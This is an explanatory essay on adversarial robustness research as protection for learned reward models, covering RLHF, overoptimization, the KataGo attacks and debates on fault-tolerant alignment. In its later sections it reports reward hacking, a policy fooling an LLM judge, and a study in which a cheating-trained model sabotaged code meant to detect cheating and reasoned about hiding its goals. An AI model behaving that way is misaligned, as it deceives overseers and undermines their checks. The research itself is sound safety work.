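# Adversarial robustness research as a way to protect learned proxy objectives from optimization

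## Learned proxies, adversarial examples and optimization

Adversarial robustness is how reliably a machine learning model gives correct outputs on inputs chosen to make it fail. Most research on it is on image classifiers. The case for it as AI safety research rests on learned proxies, which are models trained to score how well something meets a goal that is hard to write down, such as the helpfulness of an answer. Developers use these proxies to train other AI systems to produce outputs that score highly. If a proxy overrates some bad outputs, the systems may learn to produce them. For this reason, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues called for adversarially robust proxies in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Researchers disagree about whether proxies need this protection and whether work on image classifiers helps provide it. It is also unclear how much the work increases general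 AI capabilities as a side effect, which is called its capabilities externality.

### Reward models and policies

The best-known learned proxy is the reward model. Developers usually train it on human comparisons, then use its scores to train a second model, the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this method up to deep neural networks. It addressed tasks where a person can recognize good behavior but cannot demonstrate it or write a formula for it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot.

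Three processes ran side by side. The policy acted in a video game or physics simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise its predicted reward. Pairs of clips of its behavior, one or two seconds long, went to a person who picked the better one. Supervised learning fitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. For the fitting, write R(A) for the total score that the reward model gives to clip A. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is then

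P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If two clips have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 100 points to every clip would not change them. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

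Using a reward model saves human labor. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the backflip took 900 comparisons and under an hour. The reward model scored the rest, including behavior no person had seen.

With language models, the clips become responses to a prompt. In the setup of *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the policy writes a response and receives the reward model's score at the end of it. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from its starting model's:

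training reward = reward-model score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the method as collecting human comparisons, training a reward model and training a policy under a KL constraint.

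### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small for people to see could make an image classifier give almost any answer. Other networks, including ones trained on different data, also misclassified many of the altered images, so the weakness was not specific to one model. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the effect with two pictures of a panda that look identical, but the network labels only one of them "panda". More broadly, an adversarial example is any input found by search that makes a model give a badly wrong output.

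*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to small changes that add up across many inputs. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the weights have average size m, the sum moves by ε × m × n. With 150,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.1 and shifts of 0.01, the sum moves by 150, although no single input has visibly changed. Neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work, with the gradient in place of the weights. The gradient shows how the network's error responds to each pixel, and one small step in the direction that raises the error is often enough to cause a misclassification.

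Their test on handwritten digits shows that ordinary accuracy can be misleading. A network that misread about 1% of normal digits misread 89.4% of the attacked ones. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions. The effects of random noise on the weighted sum mostly cancel out, while an attack makes them add up. Adversarial training, in which the developer searches for inputs that fool the model and trains the model to answer them correctly, reduced the error rate on attacked digits to 17.9%.

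Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and know. The usual one for images is the ℓp threat model, in which the attacker may add any perturbation whose size stays below a limit ε. The p specifies how size is measured. Under ℓ∞, the most common choice, ε limits how much each color value can change. A standard test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, sets ε at 8/255 of the full range of color values.

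Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this threat model into a training objective. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimize the average loss L(θ, x, y) over images x with correct labels y. Their version is

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbation δ that most increases the classifier's loss on a given image, and the outer minimum is the defense. If the inner maximum is small enough for some image, no allowed perturbation of that image can fool the classifier, whatever method the attacker uses. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with repeated gradient steps, pulling the image back inside the limit after each step. The guarantee therefore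 depends on how closely the attack approximates the maximum. They restarted the attack 100,000 times on individual images and found no outliers with much higher loss, which is encouraging but doesn't prove anything about other kinds of attack.

Models have become more robust to adversarial examples, but slowly. The best CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of images correctly under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models published up to 2024. The most robust on CIFAR-10 classified 75.28% of images correctly when an attacker could change each color value by at most 3%. Its robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered images, 93.6% compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

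### How search defeats average accuracy

A reward model can have the same problem without an attacker, because the process that trains the policy is itself a search for high scores. The simplest such search is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1, and a model's ordinary outputs are spread evenly over that range. A reward model scores 999 outputs in 1,000 exactly right, but gives the remaining one, whose true quality is 0, the top score of 1. On a random sample of outputs, the reward model looks very accurate, with an average error of 0.001. But if the highest-scoring of N independent samples is selected, the chance of selecting a worthless output is 1 − 0.999^N, because any worthless output among the samples gets the highest score.

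| N | Chance that a worthless output wins | Average proxy score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |

N represents optimization pressure, meaning how hard a search or training process pushes for a higher proxy score. More pressure improves the outputs up to about 30 samples. After that, the proxy score keeps rising while the true value falls, which is called overoptimization. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy score without serving the goal behind it. It requires no intent, since here a program does it by sorting numbers. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, which Hendrycks and colleagues quote in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

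The harm in this example depends largely on the direction of the error. Best-of-N picks the output with the highest score, so it favors outputs that the reward model overrates. If the reward model had instead wrongly given one good output in 1,000 a score of 0, its average accuracy would have been about the same, but there would have been almost no harm, because best-of-N would have picked another good output.

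The numbers also depend on blind sampling, which is a weak form of search. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever has scored well, so a flaw that turns up once can become common. A search that follows gradients may find flaws without relying on chance, as happened with the attacked digits.

### A guarantee over everything the search can reach

What would a proxy have to satisfy for hard optimization to be safe? Let t(x) be the true value of an output x and p(x) its proxy score. Let S be the reachable set, meaning every output that the search could arrive at. Suppose that p and t differ by at most e on every output in S. Write a for the output in S with the highest proxy score and b for the one with the highest true value. Then:

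- t(a) ≥ p(a) − e, since the proxy overrates a by at most e;
- p(a) ≥ p(b), since a has the highest proxy score;
- p(b) ≥ t(b) − e, since the proxy underrates b by at most e.

Together these give t(a) ≥ t(b) − 2e. For example, if a proxy on a scale of 0 to 100 is never off by more than 3 points, the output the search selects is within 6 points of the best available. The bound holds for any amount of optimization, as long as the search stays inside S.

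This condition is stricter than it needs to be. A proxy that adds 50 points to everything has an e of 50 and still ranks the best output first every time. The proof also uses the error only at a and b, so a proxy can badly underrate most of S without harm if it rates the best output about right and doesn't overrate any output by much. The limit on overrating has to cover all of S because nobody knows in advance which output the proxy will rate highest.

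Low average error gives no such bound. In the invented example the average error is 0.001 but e, the worst-case error, is 1, so the guarantee allows a loss of 2 on a scale that only runs to 1. The same distinction appears in theoretical work on best-of-N sampling. The loss bound in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) grows with the reward model's largest error. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assumed only that the average squared error on the base model's outputs is small, and proved that the loss due to proxy errors can then grow with the square root of the product of N and that average. In the example the average squared error is also 0.001, so this square root reaches 1, the whole range of the scale, at N = 1,000.

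Low average error still gives some protection when the search is limited. Best-of-N sampling can make any given output at most N times as likely, so the expected error on the chosen output is at most N times the average error. For N = 100 in the example, this caps the expected overrating at 0.1, close to the actual 0.095. Sriraman and Block (2026) build on this fact in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by how often the chosen output beats an ordinary one, and show that by this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to the best that any method can do with the same information. They also propose picking at random from a fixed top fraction of the samples, which keeps the loss from growing as N rises. Both methods work by limiting optimization pressure, and the right setting depends on the proxy's accuracy, which developers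 may not know.

Robustness in the ℓp sense gives a worst-case guarantee only over a small set, the given inputs and everything within ε of them. A policy can go outside that set and produce a response that differs from everything in the reward model's training data in length, format and content. Raising ε until the set covers such responses would not work, because adversarial training assumes that a slightly altered input keeps its old label. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the procedure as relying on a labeler that copies labels from nearby points. Copying is reasonable for an image of a panda with faint noise added, but it fails for a proof in which one changed symbol makes a valid step invalid. A response with no labeled neighbor has no label to copy, so someone has to judge both kinds of output afresh.

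The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving into parts of S that its starting model rarely visits, where the reward model has had little training. The limit is soft. Huang and colleagues write out the policy that maximizes the penalized objective, and an output's probability under that policy still rises exponentially with its proxy score. Online feedback is meant to reduce the reward model's error wherever the policy has gone, by updating the reward model during training with new human judgments of the current policy's outputs. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely.

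## The argument that learned proxies must withstand optimization

### One paragraph from 2021

The call for robust proxies in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* takes up a single paragraph of section 4.3, which is about proxy gaming. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley wrote the paper with Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. Their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

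1. Many human goals are hard to define and measure, so developers may train a neural network to stand in for them.
2. Developers then give another agent, perhaps also a neural network, the task of maximizing that network's score.
3. The network that produces the score makes errors.
4. An agent that maximizes the score has an incentive to find and exploit those errors, much as an attacker searches for adversarial examples.

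Conclusion: developers should make learned reward functions adversarially robust and regularly test them for loopholes.

Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably assume that learned proxies will contain errors, since nobody expects a network trained on a limited set of comparisons to judge every possible output correctly. Their premise about incentives is more open to doubt, and it doesn't specify how soon an agent will find an error or how much harm will follow.

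The paper's examples of gaming involve rules that people wrote, not learned proxies. In one, which the paper presents as a story, a governor of Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In another, an agent in a boat racing game got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. These examples show that optimizers exploit bad measures, but to argue that they would also exploit learned proxies, the paper relies on the analogy with adversarial examples.

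Robustness is one of two remedies in section 4.3. The other is monitoring, which includes anomaly detectors that flag unusual behavior so that operators can stop an agent.

Section 2.2, on adversarial robustness, is motivated by security and does not mention reward models. Organizations may use neural networks to detect malware and intruders, and attackers can change their behavior to evade detection. But the section calls for the broader kind of robustness that a learned proxy would need. It warns against focusing too heavily on the ℓp threat model, because a malware author has no reason to keep a program nearly identical to a harmless one. Similarly, a policy optimized against a reward model need not produce outputs nearly identical to the reward model's training examples.

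The paper was also motivated by existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, though readers could easily miss this. Hendrycks explained why in a comment in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, which summarizes AI safety research. The paper was aimed at machine learning researchers, and Hendrycks wanted more than a third of them to work on safety. Hendrycks thought research only about artificial general intelligence would be "a nonstarter" for most academics, so the paper avoids that term and leaves existential risk implicit. Hendrycks hoped to attract researchers with interesting problems and prestige, and gave adversaries as an example of a problem that matters for both near-term and long-term safety. Hendrycks also linked adversarial robustness directly to existential risk, writing that it "is needed for proxy gaming".

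Adversarial robustness also had a practical appeal because many researchers already worked on it and could continue without accepting any particular view of advanced AI. That is a good reason to recruit them, but it doesn't show that results on image classifiers will carry over to reward models.

### The 2022 restatement

In 2022, Hendrycks and a co-author restated the argument for readers already concerned about existential risk, in the fifth post of the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. In the post, one AI system contains a learned proxy for human values, and another is tasked with maximizing the proxy's score. The post adds to the 2021 paragraph the claim that if gaming the proxy becomes difficult enough, "the optimizer can be impelled to optimize the objective correctly."

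This step depends on how hard it is to game the proxy compared with doing the task properly. Suppose a policy writes a correct proof in 1 of 100 attempts, and in 1 of 1,000 it writes a false proof that the reward model scores just as highly. Training then reinforces correct proofs ten times as often as false ones. On harder problems, the policy might find a correct proof only once in 100,000 attempts. If it still writes a high-scoring false proof once in 1,000, training reinforces false proofs 100 times as often as correct ones. A proxy that is robust enough for easy tasks may therefore fail on tasks near the limit of what the policy can do.

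The post gives a second reason for robustness that would hold even if developers stopped training against learned proxies. People and AI systems will monitor other AI systems for destructive behavior, and these monitors also have to work when something is trying to fool them.

The argument also explains why so much of the research uses images. Gradient descent is a powerful attack on image models because an attacker can change pixel values smoothly. Text consists of discrete symbols, and attacks on text models were weaker and often did not use gradients. The post predicts that attacks will get stronger as AI systems become more intelligent, so it recommends that researchers practice against the strongest attacks available. In 2022, those were attacks on image models. A defense that works for pixels may not work for a model that scores text, and the post includes this doubt in its own list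 of criticisms.

The post rates each research area from one to three dots. Adversarial robustness gets three for importance, because the authors consider high reliability necessary for safe superintelligence, and two for tractability, because there are problems ready to work on but progress is slow. It gets one for neglectedness, compared with three for honest AI, because the field is large. However, the authors say that parts of it are neglected. Academics rarely have the computing power to study large models, and few researchers work on attacks whose form is unknown in advance or whose budget is large. These conditions are also the closest to those of a policy optimizing a reward model.

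### Would a fully robust value function be safe?

The post's strongest claim is that a fully adversarially robust human value function "should be safe to optimize". Whether this is true depends on what counts as a correct output. In practice, people supply the labels for a value function, so a robust one reproduces human judgments, including mistaken ones, on every output the optimizer can reach.

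Errors in human judgment raise the earlier bound on the loss from optimizing a proxy. Suppose the proxy is always within e points of the human judgment, and the human judgment is always within d points of the true value. The proxy is then within e + d of the true value, so the bound of 2e becomes 2(e + d). Full robustness reduces e to zero, but the bound is still 2d. If people can be wrong by 40 points on a 100-point scale, the bound allows a loss of 80 points even when the proxy is fully robust.

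People make mistakes when they judge a system's behavior, and training can exploit those mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, mentions a system that learned to appear to grasp an object without grasping it, and this fooled the human evaluators. A reward model that matched their judgments perfectly would have rewarded the same behavior.

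One could instead define a correct output by its true value. The claim then holds, but almost by definition, and adversarial training could not achieve such robustness without labels better than human judgment. The proponents treat this as a separate problem. The 2021 paper notes that proxies based on human approval are susceptible to deception, and it proposes research on "value clarification", in which AI systems would help people with the philosophical work of correcting faults in their objectives. The 2022 post lists this research separately as a way to reduce proxy misspecification. The safety claim is best read more narrowly, as saying that full robustness would stop an optimizer from exploiting errors that the proxy adds to human judgment.

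### Optimization without an attacker

In the workshop talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks (2023) called a policy in training "functionally adversarial" to its proxy, although there is no intent to attack it, and concluded that a more robust proxy would reduce gaming.

The talk described an experiment for measuring the problem, and Hendrycks credited the experiment to a recent paper by Schulman and colleagues. Researchers first train a "gold" reward model on real human comparisons. The gold model then labels synthetic comparisons, which the researchers use to train a proxy. Finally, they optimize a policy against the proxy and score its outputs with both models. If the scores diverge, that is evidence of overoptimization. The design saves labor because no person has to judge the final outputs. However, it treats the gold model as correct, so it cannot reveal mistakes that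 the gold model learned from people.

### From reward models to every helper

The FAR.AI essay extends the argument beyond reward models. It observes that most plans for aligning an AI system use other AI systems to train or check it. It calls these "helpers" and the system they work on the "main system". If the main system can exploit a helper, the plan may fail. The danger depends on how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how much incentive it has to do so. The essay gives subjective ratings of both for five kinds of plan:

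| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then amplification by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
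| Auditing tools that test or inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system has the most incentive to exploit the helper when the helper's output is the training signal, because exploiting it then raises the score that training maximizes. Imitation only pushes the main system to match the demonstrations, but according to the essay, a system trained this way will probably reach no more than roughly human performance. A model that consults copies of itself has reason to avoid questions they would answer badly, although one bad answer could spread through the rest of its reasoning. An auditing tool provides no direct training signal, but if developers change the training process and try again whenever a system fails an audit, they select for systems that pass, including any that fool the tool.

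In the table, the case for robustness is much stronger for some methods than for others. These ratings are the authors' judgments, though, and no experiment supports the distinction between "medium" and "high".

Fresh human feedback reduces the danger for reward models, but the essay warns that a policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them. It gives a 20% chance that adversarial robustness will be solved before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it never will be. "Solved" here means only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Partly because of this pessimism, the essay favors alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable helper systems.

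### The attacks on KataGo

The essay argues that developers can't simply wait for better reward models, because weaknesses don't disappear as AI systems become more capable. Its main evidence comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it was far better than any human and had trained by playing against itself, in a game where each player tries to defeat the other.

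The researchers trained an adversary by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's weights. The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. After the researchers blocked such passes, the same adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

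A new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is already a superhuman level. At 10 million positions per move, it still won 72% of 50 games, slightly below the 76% reported in FAR.AI's essay.

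Human amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. Without further training, it also won 6.1% of games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

The attack on KataGo is strong evidence that a system with superhuman average performance can still have weaknesses that a modest search will find. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because Wang and colleagues deliberately attacked a frozen program, whereas developers can update a reward model during training. But their adversary had to overcome KataGo's search as well as its network, while a policy only needs one high score from a reward model.

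### Later defenses in Go

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a variant of the same attack to win 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

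Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others against newly trained attackers. KataGo's developer had kept adding attack positions to its training, but a new attacker using a larger ring beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of games against the final defender at the same search level. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. An attacker beat that program in 78% of games.

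The transformer's failure suggests that the network's design was not the main cause. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, KataGo's developer pointed to the training data. Rings rarely occur when the program plays itself, and they vary enormously in size, shape and surroundings. The network does not generalize well enough from ordinary positions to handle them. A reward model could have a similar gap wherever a policy produces outputs that are rare in the reward model's training data.

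*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. This network lost to the original ring attacker in 23.91% of games, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. However, all the games started from 24 openings that already contained a ring, and the researchers did not train a new attacker against their network. Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against a fixed attack is relatively easy, so this result is only weak evidence of how the network would fare against an attacker that adapts.

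Players still talk about the weakness. In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing deliberately strange moves, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark was not a test of current programs.

The defenses did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the program from the nine-round experiment. It won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. That is encouraging for the 2022 version of the argument, which requires only that gaming be difficult, not impossible. The defense also took a lot of computing power, mainly because the researchers had to find the attacks before they could train against them. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders.

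## Whether a learned proxy has to be robust

The 2e bound suggests three ways to make optimization safer. Developers can reduce e, the proxy's largest error on any output the search could reach, as Hendrycks and colleagues urged. They can keep the reachable set S small and update the proxy as the policy changes, so that the proxy only has to be accurate on outputs similar to ones that people have recently judged. Or they can stop maximizing a learned proxy. Critics of the case for robustness have mostly defended the second and third options.

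### Fresh labels in place of robustness

In an exchange with Adam Gleave, who wrote *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that frequent updates from online feedback repair a weak reward model as training goes on. Suppose a reward model overrates answers padded with confident filler, and the policy learns to write more of them. Human judges see some of these answers and mark them down, and the next version of the reward model stops overrating them. A determined attacker could still find other flaws, but new labels only have to arrive before the policy has gone far in exploiting any one flaw.

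On this view, poor robustness makes training more expensive because developers need more human labels to reach the same quality. Greenblatt expected the cost to stay manageable, since larger models seemed to need fewer labels. Even a policy that isn't clever can exploit a reward model, so the problem should show up early. It also makes products worse, which gives companies a reason to fix it. Greenblatt thought much the same about schemes in which AI systems help people judge difficult work. Anyone worried about the number of labels could try to reduce it directly, and Greenblatt doubted that robustness research was the best way to do that.

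All this assumes that people recognize bad outputs when they see them. Greenblatt agreed that this is necessary but considered it a different problem. That seems right, since a more robust reward model would not reduce d, the error in human judgment.

Gleave agreed with much of this. Developers release the policy, not the reward model, so a flaw in the reward model does no harm if feedback has steered the policy away from exploiting it. Gleave thought that, at worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next and never become useful, which would probably not be very dangerous.

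They disagreed about how many labels the process would need. Gleave thought the number might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the problem. As an invented example, suppose a reward model overrates 20 superficial features, such as flattery, and a response can have any combination of them. Twenty corrections may be enough if each one teaches the reward model that a feature is worthless, but people may have to make about a million if each one only teaches it that a single combination is bad. In that case, developers might do better to drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly.

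Gleave also pointed out that models remain vulnerable after explicit adversarial training, and saw no reason why the implicit kind from online feedback would work better. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because an adversarially trained classifier has to withstand new attacks after training ends, whereas developers can discard a reward model at that point.

Labels may also arrive too slowly when the task is beyond human ability. Gleave argued that training on human preferences currently works with few labels because it mostly brings out skills the starting model already has. Teaching a new skill would take many more training steps, and developers couldn't collect fresh judgments for all of them. Greenblatt replied that predicting human writing well may already require a model to be smarter than the writers, so bringing out existing skills could be enough even for superhuman performance.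 More labels don't help, though, on tasks where people can't judge the output at all. Gleave suggested that a reward model might at least learn to flag inputs that people couldn't judge, which could be easier than scoring them all correctly.

Gleave also worried that training could build a component in the policy that works against its developers if it rewards bad behavior even briefly. Later corrections might remove the component, or they might train it to avoid detection. Greenblatt doubted that occasional rewards for exploits would have much effect on how a policy behaves elsewhere. Gleave thought either view could be right and did not consider the issue central.

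### Fault-tolerant alignment

Gleave's preferred alternative to robustness research was fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that work even when the helper models are vulnerable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares this to computer security, where engineers fix bugs but also limit what a compromised program can do.

In one such method, developers train a policy against the current reward model, collect human judgments of its outputs and update the reward model. They then return the policy to its earlier checkpoint and train it again, repeating the cycle until people approve of the result. The policy they keep has never been rewarded for the exploits found in discarded runs. Each attack can fool the reward model once, as long as it doesn't keep working. The method addresses the worry about building a hostile component, but it would probably need even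 more labels than ordinary online feedback. Gleave proposed measuring how many extra labels it needs as an estimate of how serious the lack of robustness is.

If a tool for inspecting a policy isn't needed to produce the training signal, developers can prevent the policy from querying it and keep its results out of training. They can also use several kinds of checks, so that one still gives a warning if the others fail. However, the same adversarial example often fools several models, so similar reward models provide less protection than their number suggests.

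A proxy may also need to be robust only to some errors. The essay describes a hypothetical reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 points for circling the block whenever the car sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. Someone could use stickers to make the car waste time, but the reward model would still penalize crashes. A developer with this proxy has a much easier problem than one who needs every score to be right.

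### How far a policy can optimize a fixed proxy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how soon optimization goes wrong when nobody updates the proxy. It is the source of the "gold" model design that Hendrycks described. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, while the proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimized language models against the proxies using best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning.

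They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting model. With the starting score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods, but in both curves α sets the initial gain and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Halving β therefore doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs.

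Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. This supports Greenblatt's expectation that scale helps. The larger policy gained less from optimization but did not begin to overoptimize noticeably sooner, which is mild evidence against the idea that more capable policies exploit flaws in their proxies more readily. However, the experiment compared only two policy sizes, both tiny by today's standards.

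The results were less encouraging about the KL penalty, which Gleave had thought might be enough to make robustness unnecessary. In these experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, so a developer who doesn't know where the gold score peaks would still have to guess when to stop.

Greenblatt had also mentioned direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and thought it should remove the robustness problem from ordinary preference training. Gleave suspected that the problem would persist less visibly, and suggested testing this as Gao and colleagues had. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later ran such a test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* and found that quality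 again rose and then fell as policies moved away from their starting models, sometimes before training had gone through the data once. As Gleave suspected, learning from a limited set of comparisons still causes errors when there is no separate reward model.

### Whether updates keep up

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests both a fixed proxy and an updated one. To test the fixed proxy, the researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed early in training but then diverged, and they diverged later when the reward models were larger.

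They also updated their reward models and policies about once a week with comparisons of the newest policies' outputs, and human judges preferred the resulting policies. To check that this wasn't just due to more data, the researchers compared two policies trained on equal amounts, and people preferred the one whose data included comparisons from the updated models. Fresh labels clearly helped, at least for ordinary conversation, which people can judge fairly easily. The test doesn't show how many labels a harder task would need.

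Reward models have since become much larger, but scale alone has not eliminated their flaws. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning to write poor responses that reward models score highly. It succeeded against large reward models, including Nemotron 340B. However, the researchers trained this policy specifically to find flaws, whereas an ordinary policy finds them only if exploiting them is an easier way to get a high score than doing the task.

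In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary policy found a way to exploit its judge. The researchers were training the policy to answer questions, using a language model to judge each answer against a reference answer. The policy stopped answering and wrote only short openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, which the judge often marked as correct. Several leading models made the same mistake when used as judges, and some accepted a single punctuation mark. Adding such openings, labeled as wrong, to a judge's training data almost eliminated the errors.

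This case fits Greenblatt's description well. The exploit was crude, it obviously ruined the policy, and the researchers had commercial and scientific reasons to fix it. The case also shows that a capable judge offers little protection by default. A subtler exploit, such as a plausible argument with a hidden mistake, would be harder to notice and would require more expert labels to correct.

### Whether the failures are benign

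An experiment at Anthropic is relevant to Greenblatt's doubt that rewards for exploits affect behavior elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training on which the cheats worked. One cheat was to end the test program early with a code that signals success.

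When the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unlike the training tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about concealing harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

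This experiment used a programmed reward, which the model received when its code appeared to pass automated tests. The result therefore does not show that exploiting a learned reward model has the same effect. It does show that rewarding exploits can cause more than a loss of quality, the possibility Gleave had raised.

Whether this finding transfers to learned proxies may depend on the exploit. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated almost all the time, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75–90%. The wider misbehavior therefore seems to depend on the model treating what it does as a violation. Ending a test program early is plainly cheating, but writing slightly longer answers because a reward model overrates length is not, and a policy may learn nothing else from doing it. Deliberately misleading a judge is closer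 to the programming case.

The change in instructions also took little effort and worked without making the reward more robust, which is a point in favor of fault tolerance. But developers have to know that cheating is likely before they can choose such instructions, and they may not know this if exploits of a learned proxy go unnoticed.

### Agents that do not aim for a high grade

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the search for a robust proxy is a mistake. He was criticizing a design in which an AI system proposes plans and mainly aims to get a high score for them from a grader. If the system can consider an enormous range of plans, some will fool the grader, and the system will look for them. Turner thought that no realistic grader could withstand that search. The problem would arise even for a goal as simple as petting dogs or moving a strawberry, which suggested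 to him that the cause was the design, not the difficulty of describing human values.

Turner illustrated the alternative with two children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child becomes more intelligent, he learns what sways his mother's judgment, and might find a meaningless scribble that makes her give him a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second child has no reason to look for the scribble, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

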